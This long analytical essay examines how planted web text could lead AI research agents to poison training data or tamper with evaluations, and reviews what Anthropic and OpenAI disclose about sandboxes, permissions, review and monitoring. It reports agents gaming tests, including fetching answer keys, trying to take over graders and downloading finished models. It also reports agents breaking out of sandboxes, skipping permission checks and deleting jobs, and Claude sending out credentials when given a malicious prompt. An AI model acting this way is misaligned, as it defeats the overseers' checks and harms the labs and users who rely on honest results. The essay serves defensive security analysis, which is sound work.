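In April, after the rollback, Anthropic described the direct effects of reward hacking on Mythos Preview as "mitigated but not eliminated". The reasoning error didn't lead the company to restart training either, and it released the model to a small group of customers while the error's effect was still uncertain. A lab has to weigh the cost of redoing training against the harm it expects, so a known fault may remain in a finished model.

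### The ByteDance intern

The one confirmed case of deliberate interference with training involved an employee. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project. The intern was on the commercialisation technology team, which works on advertising, according to Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. Fox Business' *Social media giant parent fires intern for 'maliciously' interfering with AI project* adds that the company described the project as research.

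Claims of greater damage had spread on Chinese social media before ByteDance commented. Digital Watch's *ByteDance fires intern for disrupting AI training* reports that the company denied losing more than $10 million and said its commercial operations and large language models were unaffected. Computing's *ByteDance fires intern for sabotage of AI project* reports that it also called accounts of disruption to 8,000 graphics processors inaccurate. The $10 million figure still appeared as fact in the headline of Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*. The higher figures come only from rumour, though ByteDance had reason to play down its losses.

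The case still shows that a junior employee was able to disrupt model training at a large technology company. The public record doesn't establish how the intern did it, how long the disruption lasted or what happened to the models, so the case is better evidence about access than about effects. An agent with an intern's permissions could reach the same systems. But the intern had a motive and presumably knew how colleagues worked, and an outsider would have to give the agent both through planted text.

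### Scores that agents can look up

An evaluation can give a wrong result even if no one has altered it. If an agent can use the web during a test, it may find the solution there, and the score will then measure its ability to search. Some agents in PostTrainBench, for example, downloaded a finished model, so a reader who accepted their scores would have credited them with training skills they had not shown.

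OpenAI's agents went further in July, when they broke into Hugging Face and replaced a test image. In a simulation modelled on that incident, Hacker-Opus tried to use Hugging Face to fetch the answer key and then tried to take over the grader.

Finding test answers online usually raises an agent's score. In a test for dangerous abilities, this makes a lab more cautious than it needs to be, which wastes effort but is fairly safe. In a test of whether agents can do useful research, it could lead a lab to give them more responsibility than they can handle. An outsider who wanted a dangerous model released would need to lower the model's score on a test for dangerous abilities, and none of these cases shows that web access can do that.

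One remedy is to include tasks that have no honest solution, so that any pass is a sign of cheating. After the incidents of 2026, Anthropic added a hacking exercise of this kind to its pre-release tests to see whether a model will exceed the limits set for it. The same kind of task could also reveal a leaked answer key.

### Finding a fault that someone planted

Tampering matters less if people or models can reliably detect it. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested Anthropic's pre-release auditing methods on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three sabotage-trained models and did not flag either of the harmless ones.

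A perfect score on three models is encouraging but not very informative, because a true detection rate of only 37% would still produce one 5% of the time. The saboteurs also had not been trained to conceal their actions. A backdoor that waits for a trigger would be a much harder test.

Anthropic acknowledged in September that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as it found in that year's hacking incidents. Qi and colleagues likewise found that normal behavioural tests gave little sign that anything was wrong with Hacker-Opus. They expect auditors to need new techniques, such as inspecting a model's internal workings.

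A lab may have a better chance of catching a fault during training. When Anthropic tested a key part of its training monitor on a set of realistic reward hacks, that part detected about 90% of them often enough to rate them as severe problems. The hacks it missed included cases where the model completed only the graded part of a task, or stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. Detection was less reliable when a model could repeatedly revise the records to avoid being caught.

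Good detection also doesn't help if people ignore the result. Anthropic found that in some cases its human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, and the faulty environments stayed in use for longer. OpenAI's staff made a similar decision in June when they let a suspicious test run continue.

These tests all examined a model or its behaviour, while a reviewer of an agent's work usually sees a change to code or data. The accidental exposure of Claude's reasoning is closer to what a reviewer would see, because it came from faulty machine-learning code that nobody caught for several models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that the problem would have been easy to find. The post is openly speculative about what happened inside the company, but it suggests that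 inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have been enough, and that noticing the problem should have taken someone a few hours.

The arithmetic supports this. If 8% of inputs contained the fault and the inspector recognised it on sight, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 random inputs was

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.9998.

But Redwood Research also describes an earlier error at Anthropic that exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples. The same inspection would have had at most about a 1% chance of finding it. Random checks can therefore catch common faults with little effort, but they almost always miss rare ones.

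Poisoned documents can be far rarer still, and made up 0.00016% of the text in Souly and colleagues' largest run. If all documents were the same length, someone would have to read about 1.9 million of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one that was poisoned, and would then have to recognise it. For a stored dataset, it works better to compare its current fingerprint with a recorded one, which reveals a single changed document as easily as a million, as long as the agents that can edit the dataset can't also edit the recorded fingerprint.

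## What labs disclose about sandboxes, permissions and review

A lab's permissions determine whether an agent that edits a dataset can also change the dataset's recorded fingerprint. Outsiders learn about these permissions almost entirely from the labs' own documents. Anthropic and OpenAI have published the most, largely in response to the incidents of summer 2026. Both companies describe finished work alongside work still under way, and outsiders have tested very little of it.

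### Anthropic's clusters and accounts

*How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, says that Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused to do a year earlier. According to Anthropic's April alignment risk update, Claude Mythos Preview couldn't manage access controls but had the opportunity to carry out most of the harmful actions being assessed. The list of assessed actions included poisoning training data and putting backdoors in code. Anthropic concluded that limits on the model's access weren't enough on their own to rule out any of them.

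That same April, the company began a large effort to harden its systems. Its security team had decided that exposure was growing faster than defences, partly because older access controls were no longer adequate for autonomous agents. According to Anthropic, about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, some researchers left model training to help, and product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the criteria to return to normal work.

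As a result, Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. An agent on such a cluster can't open an arbitrary web page, so it won't read anything planted there. This is probably the most useful measure that either company has reported, because it acts on the first of the five links in the attack path and doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. But "by default" implies exceptions, which Anthropic doesn't list. It also doesn't say whether the rule covers the roughly 30,000 agents on its main internal platform, many of which may run elsewhere.

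Anthropic also reduced the number of people and programs with standing access (permission they hold all the time) to systems containing model weights or customer data. This should make checkpoints harder to alter, but the company gives no numbers and doesn't distinguish read access from write access. It may well have tightened access to training datasets, training environments and evaluations too, but it doesn't mention them, and a small edit would be hardest to notice there.

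Anthropic has an automated reviewer check infrastructure code for bad changes before it is merged. The April update classifies AI-assisted review as a "blocking" intervention, which suggests that the reviewer can stop a merge, not just comment on it. It isn't clear whether a data-cleaning script counts as infrastructure code, or whether a person must also approve the change.

The most autonomous internal agents run either in sandboxes or under auto mode's classifiers. A sandbox limits what an agent can reach regardless of what it has read, while a classifier has to detect a dangerous action. Auto mode's classifier missed some dangerous actions in tests, and its original design didn't check edits inside an agent's own project folder.

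An accident at Anthropic shows why permissions inside a cluster matter. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which summarises the company's 186-page report of that name, describes a case in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs, though as far as anyone knows, nobody had asked it to. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks. No outsider was involved, and the summary doesn't identify the jobs as training runs.

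### OpenAI's research network

Before July 2026, agents in OpenAI's research environment typically had a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. OpenAI controlled their network access separately. Some workloads (individual training or evaluation jobs) had no internet access, while others could get packages from an internal service or open web pages through a central service called WebCache. OpenAI says it was balancing security against usefulness, given the threats it knew about at the time.

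OpenAI has since moved that balance towards security. It is limiting outbound access to a tightly controlled list of destinations, and it bars high-risk or untrusted workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another system with internet access. Those workloads may use only a cached web service, and only where a specific workflow needs it. Other research workloads can also use the service, sometimes to fetch live pages, if OpenAI approves it case by case.

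High-risk code written by models must also run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates the code from the physical machine. The sandbox and the cluster each have their own network controls, so if one set fails, the other should still keep the code from getting out. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that these sandboxes can still reach. This matters because in July agents got out mainly through the package service rather than through the sandbox wall.

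OpenAI lists all this under the heading "Changes made", but describes several items as still in progress. For example, it was still developing tools that will let staff quickly stop all evaluation runs of a given type, agent or task at once. Under a new rule, OpenAI expects people who receive a serious alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule may help more than the tools, and might have changed the decision in June to let the suspicious run continue.

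These measures are mostly designed to contain a misbehaving agent. They do less to protect against planted text, because a cached copy of a web page contains the same words as the original. OpenAI could use a cache to scan each page once and to keep a record of what its agents read, which would help an investigator, but it doesn't say that it does either.

A list of approved destinations can also let data out if an attacker can use a service on the list. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs in a virtual machine and could contact Anthropic's own servers because the product needs them. An outside researcher showed that a file with hidden instructions could make Claude upload a user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network control allowed the upload because the destination was on the list. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's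 own token, and now thinks of approving a domain as granting access to every function available there. The preset list in Rehberger's test of Codex had failed for much the same reason.

### The measures and the links

The table lists each reported measure with the link in the attack path it is mainly meant to break. The last column covers checks of the measure as the lab uses it internally.

| Measure | Link | Lab and reported status | Outside check |
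|---|---|---|---|
| Block outbound traffic by default | Agent reads planted text | Anthropic, done | None published |
| Limit outbound access to approved destinations | Agent reads planted text | OpenAI, under way | CrowdStrike advised on changes, no published test |
| Train models to resist unverified channels | Agent follows it | OpenAI, being expanded | None published |
| Sandboxes or classifiers for the most autonomous agents | Agent follows it, or can write to something that matters | Anthropic, in place | Outsiders tested auto mode as a product |
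| Fewer accounts with standing access | Agent can write to something that matters | Anthropic, done | None published |
| Virtual machines with two network layers | Agent can write to something that matters | OpenAI, required for high-risk code | None published |
| Hardened shared services | Agent can write to something that matters | OpenAI, under way | None published |
| Automated review of infrastructure code | Change passes review | Anthropic, in place | None published |
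| Monitoring of agents' work | Change takes effect before anyone catches it | Both, expanded since July | A METR staff member tested Anthropic's |
| Faster shutdown of evaluations | Change takes effect before anyone catches it | OpenAI, in development | None published |

CrowdStrike, a security company, also helped validate the main findings of OpenAI's investigation. The review by METR and Redwood Research didn't cover the planned fixes, so no outsider has publicly confirmed that the new network controls work.

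Labs disclose less about review than about anything else in the table, although review is the main defence when an agent has permission to edit the data pipeline. The public knows that Anthropic has an automated reviewer but knows almost nothing about how well it performs. OpenAI's action plan lists no equivalent for changes agents make to training code or data, though it includes stronger filtering of model-written data that could teach bad behaviour.

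### Monitoring

Both labs use models to search records of their agents' actions for signs of deception, sabotage, data theft or attempts to get around safeguards, and to bring the worst cases to a person.

Anthropic monitors the reasoning of agents in its most common internal tools and samples other traffic. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a second stage removes false alarms and passes about 50 records a week to researchers. Since July, Anthropic has extended this monitoring to most other internal uses of agents built on its leading models. OpenAI aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools and to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying event. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour.

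Most of this happens after the agent has acted. That is often soon enough for a training dataset, which may sit in storage for days before a run uses it, but much less often for a script that runs overnight. Anthropic also has a real-time classifier that blocks an agent's attempts to break out of its sandbox during evaluations and in higher-risk training environments. In evaluations, it also ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier would help if planted text told an agent to escape, but it would not block a bad edit the agent made within its normal permissions.

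Only Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have published anything about this kind of monitoring. They test their monitoring with artificial records of misbehaviour or with cases that employees have already noticed. Neither company has published enough for an outsider to estimate how often monitoring would bring a real attack to a person's attention, or how quickly.

### Approval fatigue

Labs could instead ask a person to approve each action before an agent takes it, as Claude Code did at first. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved about 93% of these requests. The figure it gave in August was 97%.

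Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless and should be approved, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The study of paid testers described earlier is better evidence that people stop paying attention. Anthropic also found that experienced users let Claude act without approval about twice as often as new users did, but interrupted it more often while it worked. They had moved from checking each step to watching for trouble. That could work for one agent whose work a person understands, but it is unlikely to work for dozens running at once.

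Hostile text can also reach an agent through a person. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt disguised as a routine request for help. Anthropic reran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of those runs. The employee supplied the text directly, so this was not indirect prompt injection, and Claude had every reason to think it was following its user's instructions. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outbound connections would have stopped the attack.

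After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on Anthropic's internal Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Anthropic added a marker to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked up the text. It doesn't report that any agent did. But blocking the public web doesn't remove every place where an agent might encounter hostile instructions, since employees sometimes bring such text into internal systems for legitimate reasons.

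### What isolation costs

A research agent that can't install packages or read documentation is much less useful. It may need a library that nobody has copied to the internal mirror yet, or a paper published that morning. Making an exception for each one takes someone's time. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure it for each new capability.

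Virtual machines also create problems. In the first version of Claude Cowork, any failure while the virtual machine started made the whole product unusable, so Anthropic moved the part that runs the model out of the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside. Customers' security teams then complained that their monitoring software didn't cover activity inside the machine. A lab that isolates its agents would face the same trade-off and would have to build its own way to observe what happens inside.

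Blocking access can make agents behave worse if their tasks still require it. On May 8, 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs was given a spreadsheet task that required files on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. OpenAI hadn't intended the task to be impossible. The agent kept trying and eventually attempted, without success, to get internet access through the package service. This happened two months before the attack on Hugging Face, during an office task, not a hacking test. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to confirm that every challenge is solvable before they run it, and to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as facts about the environment. Labs would be wise to do the same for ordinary research tasks when they take away an agent's browser.

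But isolation also saves some work. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in the company's internal use, because a sandboxed agent can work within set limits without stopping to ask. A sandbox may therefore be safer and faster for a task that needs nothing from outside. Isolation adds work mostly for tasks that need new material.

Neither company has published an estimate of how much its new restrictions slow research. Anthropic's willingness to reassign 150 engineers and pause features suggests that it thinks the restrictions are worth some delay. But its agents speed up its work a great deal, and pressure to grant exceptions will return as memories of the summer fade. It would be safer to split the work between two agents. One could read the web and write notes on a machine with no access to training systems, and the other could edit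 the pipeline without seeing the web. The notes might still pass on a false claim, and Anthropic warns that a main agent may trust another agent's summary more than the raw page. So someone would still have to check the notes, though they should be much shorter than the original pages.

### Whom the risk reports treat as the attacker

Anthropic's risk reports are the most detailed public attempt by a lab to assess tampering with its own models. They list "pathways" by which an AI model could cause serious harm from inside an organisation. Two of these pathways closely match the attack considered here: poisoning the training data of future models, and planting backdoors in code to help future misaligned models.

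In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) and its April update, the attacker is the model itself. The February report defines sabotage as something a model does "autonomously" with the access its organisation has given it. The April update uses nearly the same definition and excludes "honest mistakes" and "intentional misuse" by people. In February, Anthropic had counted innocent mistakes among the possible causes of sabotage.

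An agent that spoils a dataset because it believed a false statement on a web page has arguably made an honest mistake. The case is less clear if it knowingly obeys a stranger's command to insert a backdoor, because the April definition covers actions that go against Claude's published principles, whether or not the model intends harm. But the report's evidence wasn't gathered with such an agent in mind.

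This affects the conclusions because of how Anthropic estimates risk. It asks how likely the model is to attempt a harmful action, and then how likely the attempt is to succeed:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt).

Anthropic estimates the chance of an attempt from audits and observations of how Claude normally behaves. This evidence can show that Claude is unlikely to decide on its own to poison a dataset, but not how it behaves after reading text written to make it do so. Attack success rates in controlled tests are better evidence of that. The chance that an attempt succeeds depends on permissions, review and monitoring, and that part of the assessment applies almost unchanged to an outsider's attack.

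The August report separates misalignment that arises by itself from misalignment that someone engineers, including by poisoning data (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment as low because inserting a capable backdoor that survives training and escapes detection would be difficult, and few people would have a motive to cause a catastrophe this way.

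Both points have some merit. In the experiments described earlier, ordinary safety training removed some backdoors but left others almost untouched. One of these, in results published two months after Anthropic's report, made a finished agent run an attacker's command. The argument about motive fits criminals better than it fits a government that wants a rival's models to fail at a useful moment. Such a government may also be satisfied with less than a catastrophe, and Anthropic's report doesn't cover lesser harm.

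Anthropic discusses prompt injection in a different chapter, on biological weapons. It considers a scenario in which an outsider hijacks an agent that has broad internet access and is exempt from some of the usual filters, then uses it for dangerous biological work. The company thinks this is extremely unlikely to help anyone much. It argues that if people could reliably hijack such agents, they would already be doing so on a large scale to get free use of the models, and no one seems to have managed it.

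That argument doesn't apply well to training infrastructure. Stealing computing time at scale requires an attack that keeps working day after day, whereas altering a dataset might take only one success against one agent. An attacker who had found a way in would also have good reason not to risk losing it by stealing computing time.

Anthropic has considered outsiders who poison a model and outsiders who hijack an agent for some other purpose, but neither summary of the August report describes an assessment of outsiders who hijack an agent to poison a model. The company could probably add that assessment without much new work, since it already assesses the same permissions and reviewers for its other pathways.

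In August, Anthropic raised its overall estimate of risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company still thought its formal arguments probably supported "very low". These labels are of little use for judging the attack considered here, because they describe the risk from models that act on their own.

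### What METR has reviewed

METR has reviewed several of these assessments. The earliest was a practice report from October 2025 by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues at Anthropic, who rated the risk of catastrophic misaligned actions by the company's models as very low but not fully negligible. METR and internal reviewers at Anthropic accepted that rating but doubted some of the evidence for it. METR (2026) also agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 but found several of the supporting claims weak.

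METR was more critical of the February Risk Report's section on automated research, which concerns how far AI might speed up AI development. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR judged that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR published two versions in May, one reviewing the text it first received and one anticipating Anthropic's corrections, and told readers to rely on the first. This was sensible because a review of only the corrected text would have hidden the company's errors.

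These reviews are valuable mostly as a check on reasoning. METR saw some non-public evidence, but it assessed written arguments about models acting on their own and did not test whether a cluster blocks outbound traffic. Its most practical contribution came in February and March, when a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

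No outsider had formally reviewed the August report when it appeared. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, could have asked for a review but hadn't, thezvi notes. One failure described in the report suggests why a review would be useful. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting turned off the filters for biological misuse on all traffic from the contractors who rate Claude's answers, and also stopped the system from recording what the filters would have caught. Anthropic later found no evidence of harm, but for nearly a year it had believed that a safeguard was running when it wasn't. The same could be true of a safeguard on training data.

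### Standards written for theft

Anthropic's most specific security disclosures are about the theft of model weights. The August report lists ten controls, including two-person approval for access to weights, an allowlist of programs that can run, physical security keys, and a cap on how much data can leave the network. The public version omits caveats on six of them.

Some of these measures would also hinder tampering. Requiring two people to approve access should stop a lone agent from altering a checkpoint, provided the rule covers write access and neither approver is another agent. The cap on outgoing data is a good defence against theft because weights are enormous files, but it does not stop a change of a few lines made inside the network. Labs have disclosed far more about confidentiality (keeping information secret) than about integrity (keeping it unaltered).

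The best-known standard, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), has the same emphasis. Published by RAND, an American research organisation, it defines five levels of security by the attacker a lab could withstand, from amateurs at the first level, through criminal groups and insiders at the third, to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states at the fifth. Anthropic says its current protections are designed to stop criminal groups, activists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states using chains of unknown software flaws. It adds that no leading AI developer can yet stop such states. Anthropic's protections roughly match RAND's third level, except that they are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders.

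A hijacked agent is hard to place on this scale because it has an insider's permissions, but the person directing it may have only enough skill to write a persuasive web page. A lab could meet a demanding standard against theft and still be exposed to this kind of attack if its agents can write to training data after reading the open web.

Guidance from the US government deals more directly with tampering. In 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) extended its secure software guidelines to AI models. The additions include confirming the integrity of training, testing and fine-tuning data before using it. In May 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners recommended securing AI data by tracking where it came from, verifying it with cryptographic fingerprints, and signing trusted revisions so that later changes are detectable,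 much as publishers can sign models.

This advice is voluntary and was not written with thousands of web-reading agents in mind, but it describes the right check for the last two links. However, a fingerprint won't reveal a bad change that a reviewer approved, because the lab would then sign the altered data as a trusted revision. Neither Anthropic's August post nor OpenAI's action plan mentions fingerprints or signatures for training data, though both companies may use them, since they are ordinary engineering practice.

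### What remains undisclosed

Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the main Chinese labs, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, appear not to have published a comparable account. Google DeepMind's safety framework ties the protection of model weights to a model's abilities, using security levels based on RAND's, but it doesn't describe what the company's own research agents can read or change. Google has also described how it fixed Gemini CLI, but that account covers a product and its public repository. For the other labs, the public can't tell whether an agent that edits training code may also browse the web.

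A lab that discloses little may still have strong controls. Google, for example, has defended its large internal networks against states since long before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. Anthropic and OpenAI published most of their detail after something had gone wrong, so their disclosures don't show that their controls are strong. Ranking labs by how much they admit would be a mistake, and it would discourage the ones that admit most.

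Labs also have good reasons for keeping some things private. Anthropic left details of its monitoring out of the public report to keep them out of search results and the training data of future models. Willison, who often complains that sandboxing products are too poorly documented to trust, called Anthropic's May account of its own products "fantastic". But the company has published nothing as thorough about the clusters where it trains Claude.

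Questions from officials have produced only some of the missing information. Representative Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic on August 10 about its security incidents, and the company replied two weeks later. His office then sent a follow-up letter listing questions that Anthropic hadn't fully answered, including which models, dates and types of evaluation its search of 141,006 runs had covered, and whether anyone had warned the company beforehand.

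None of the labs has published the facts most relevant to planted text, though a lab could do so without helping an attacker. These facts are whether any agent that can write to training data, checkpoints or evaluations can also open live web pages, whether a person must approve such an agent's changes, and how often the lab's reviewers catch harmful changes that its own staff have inserted as a test.
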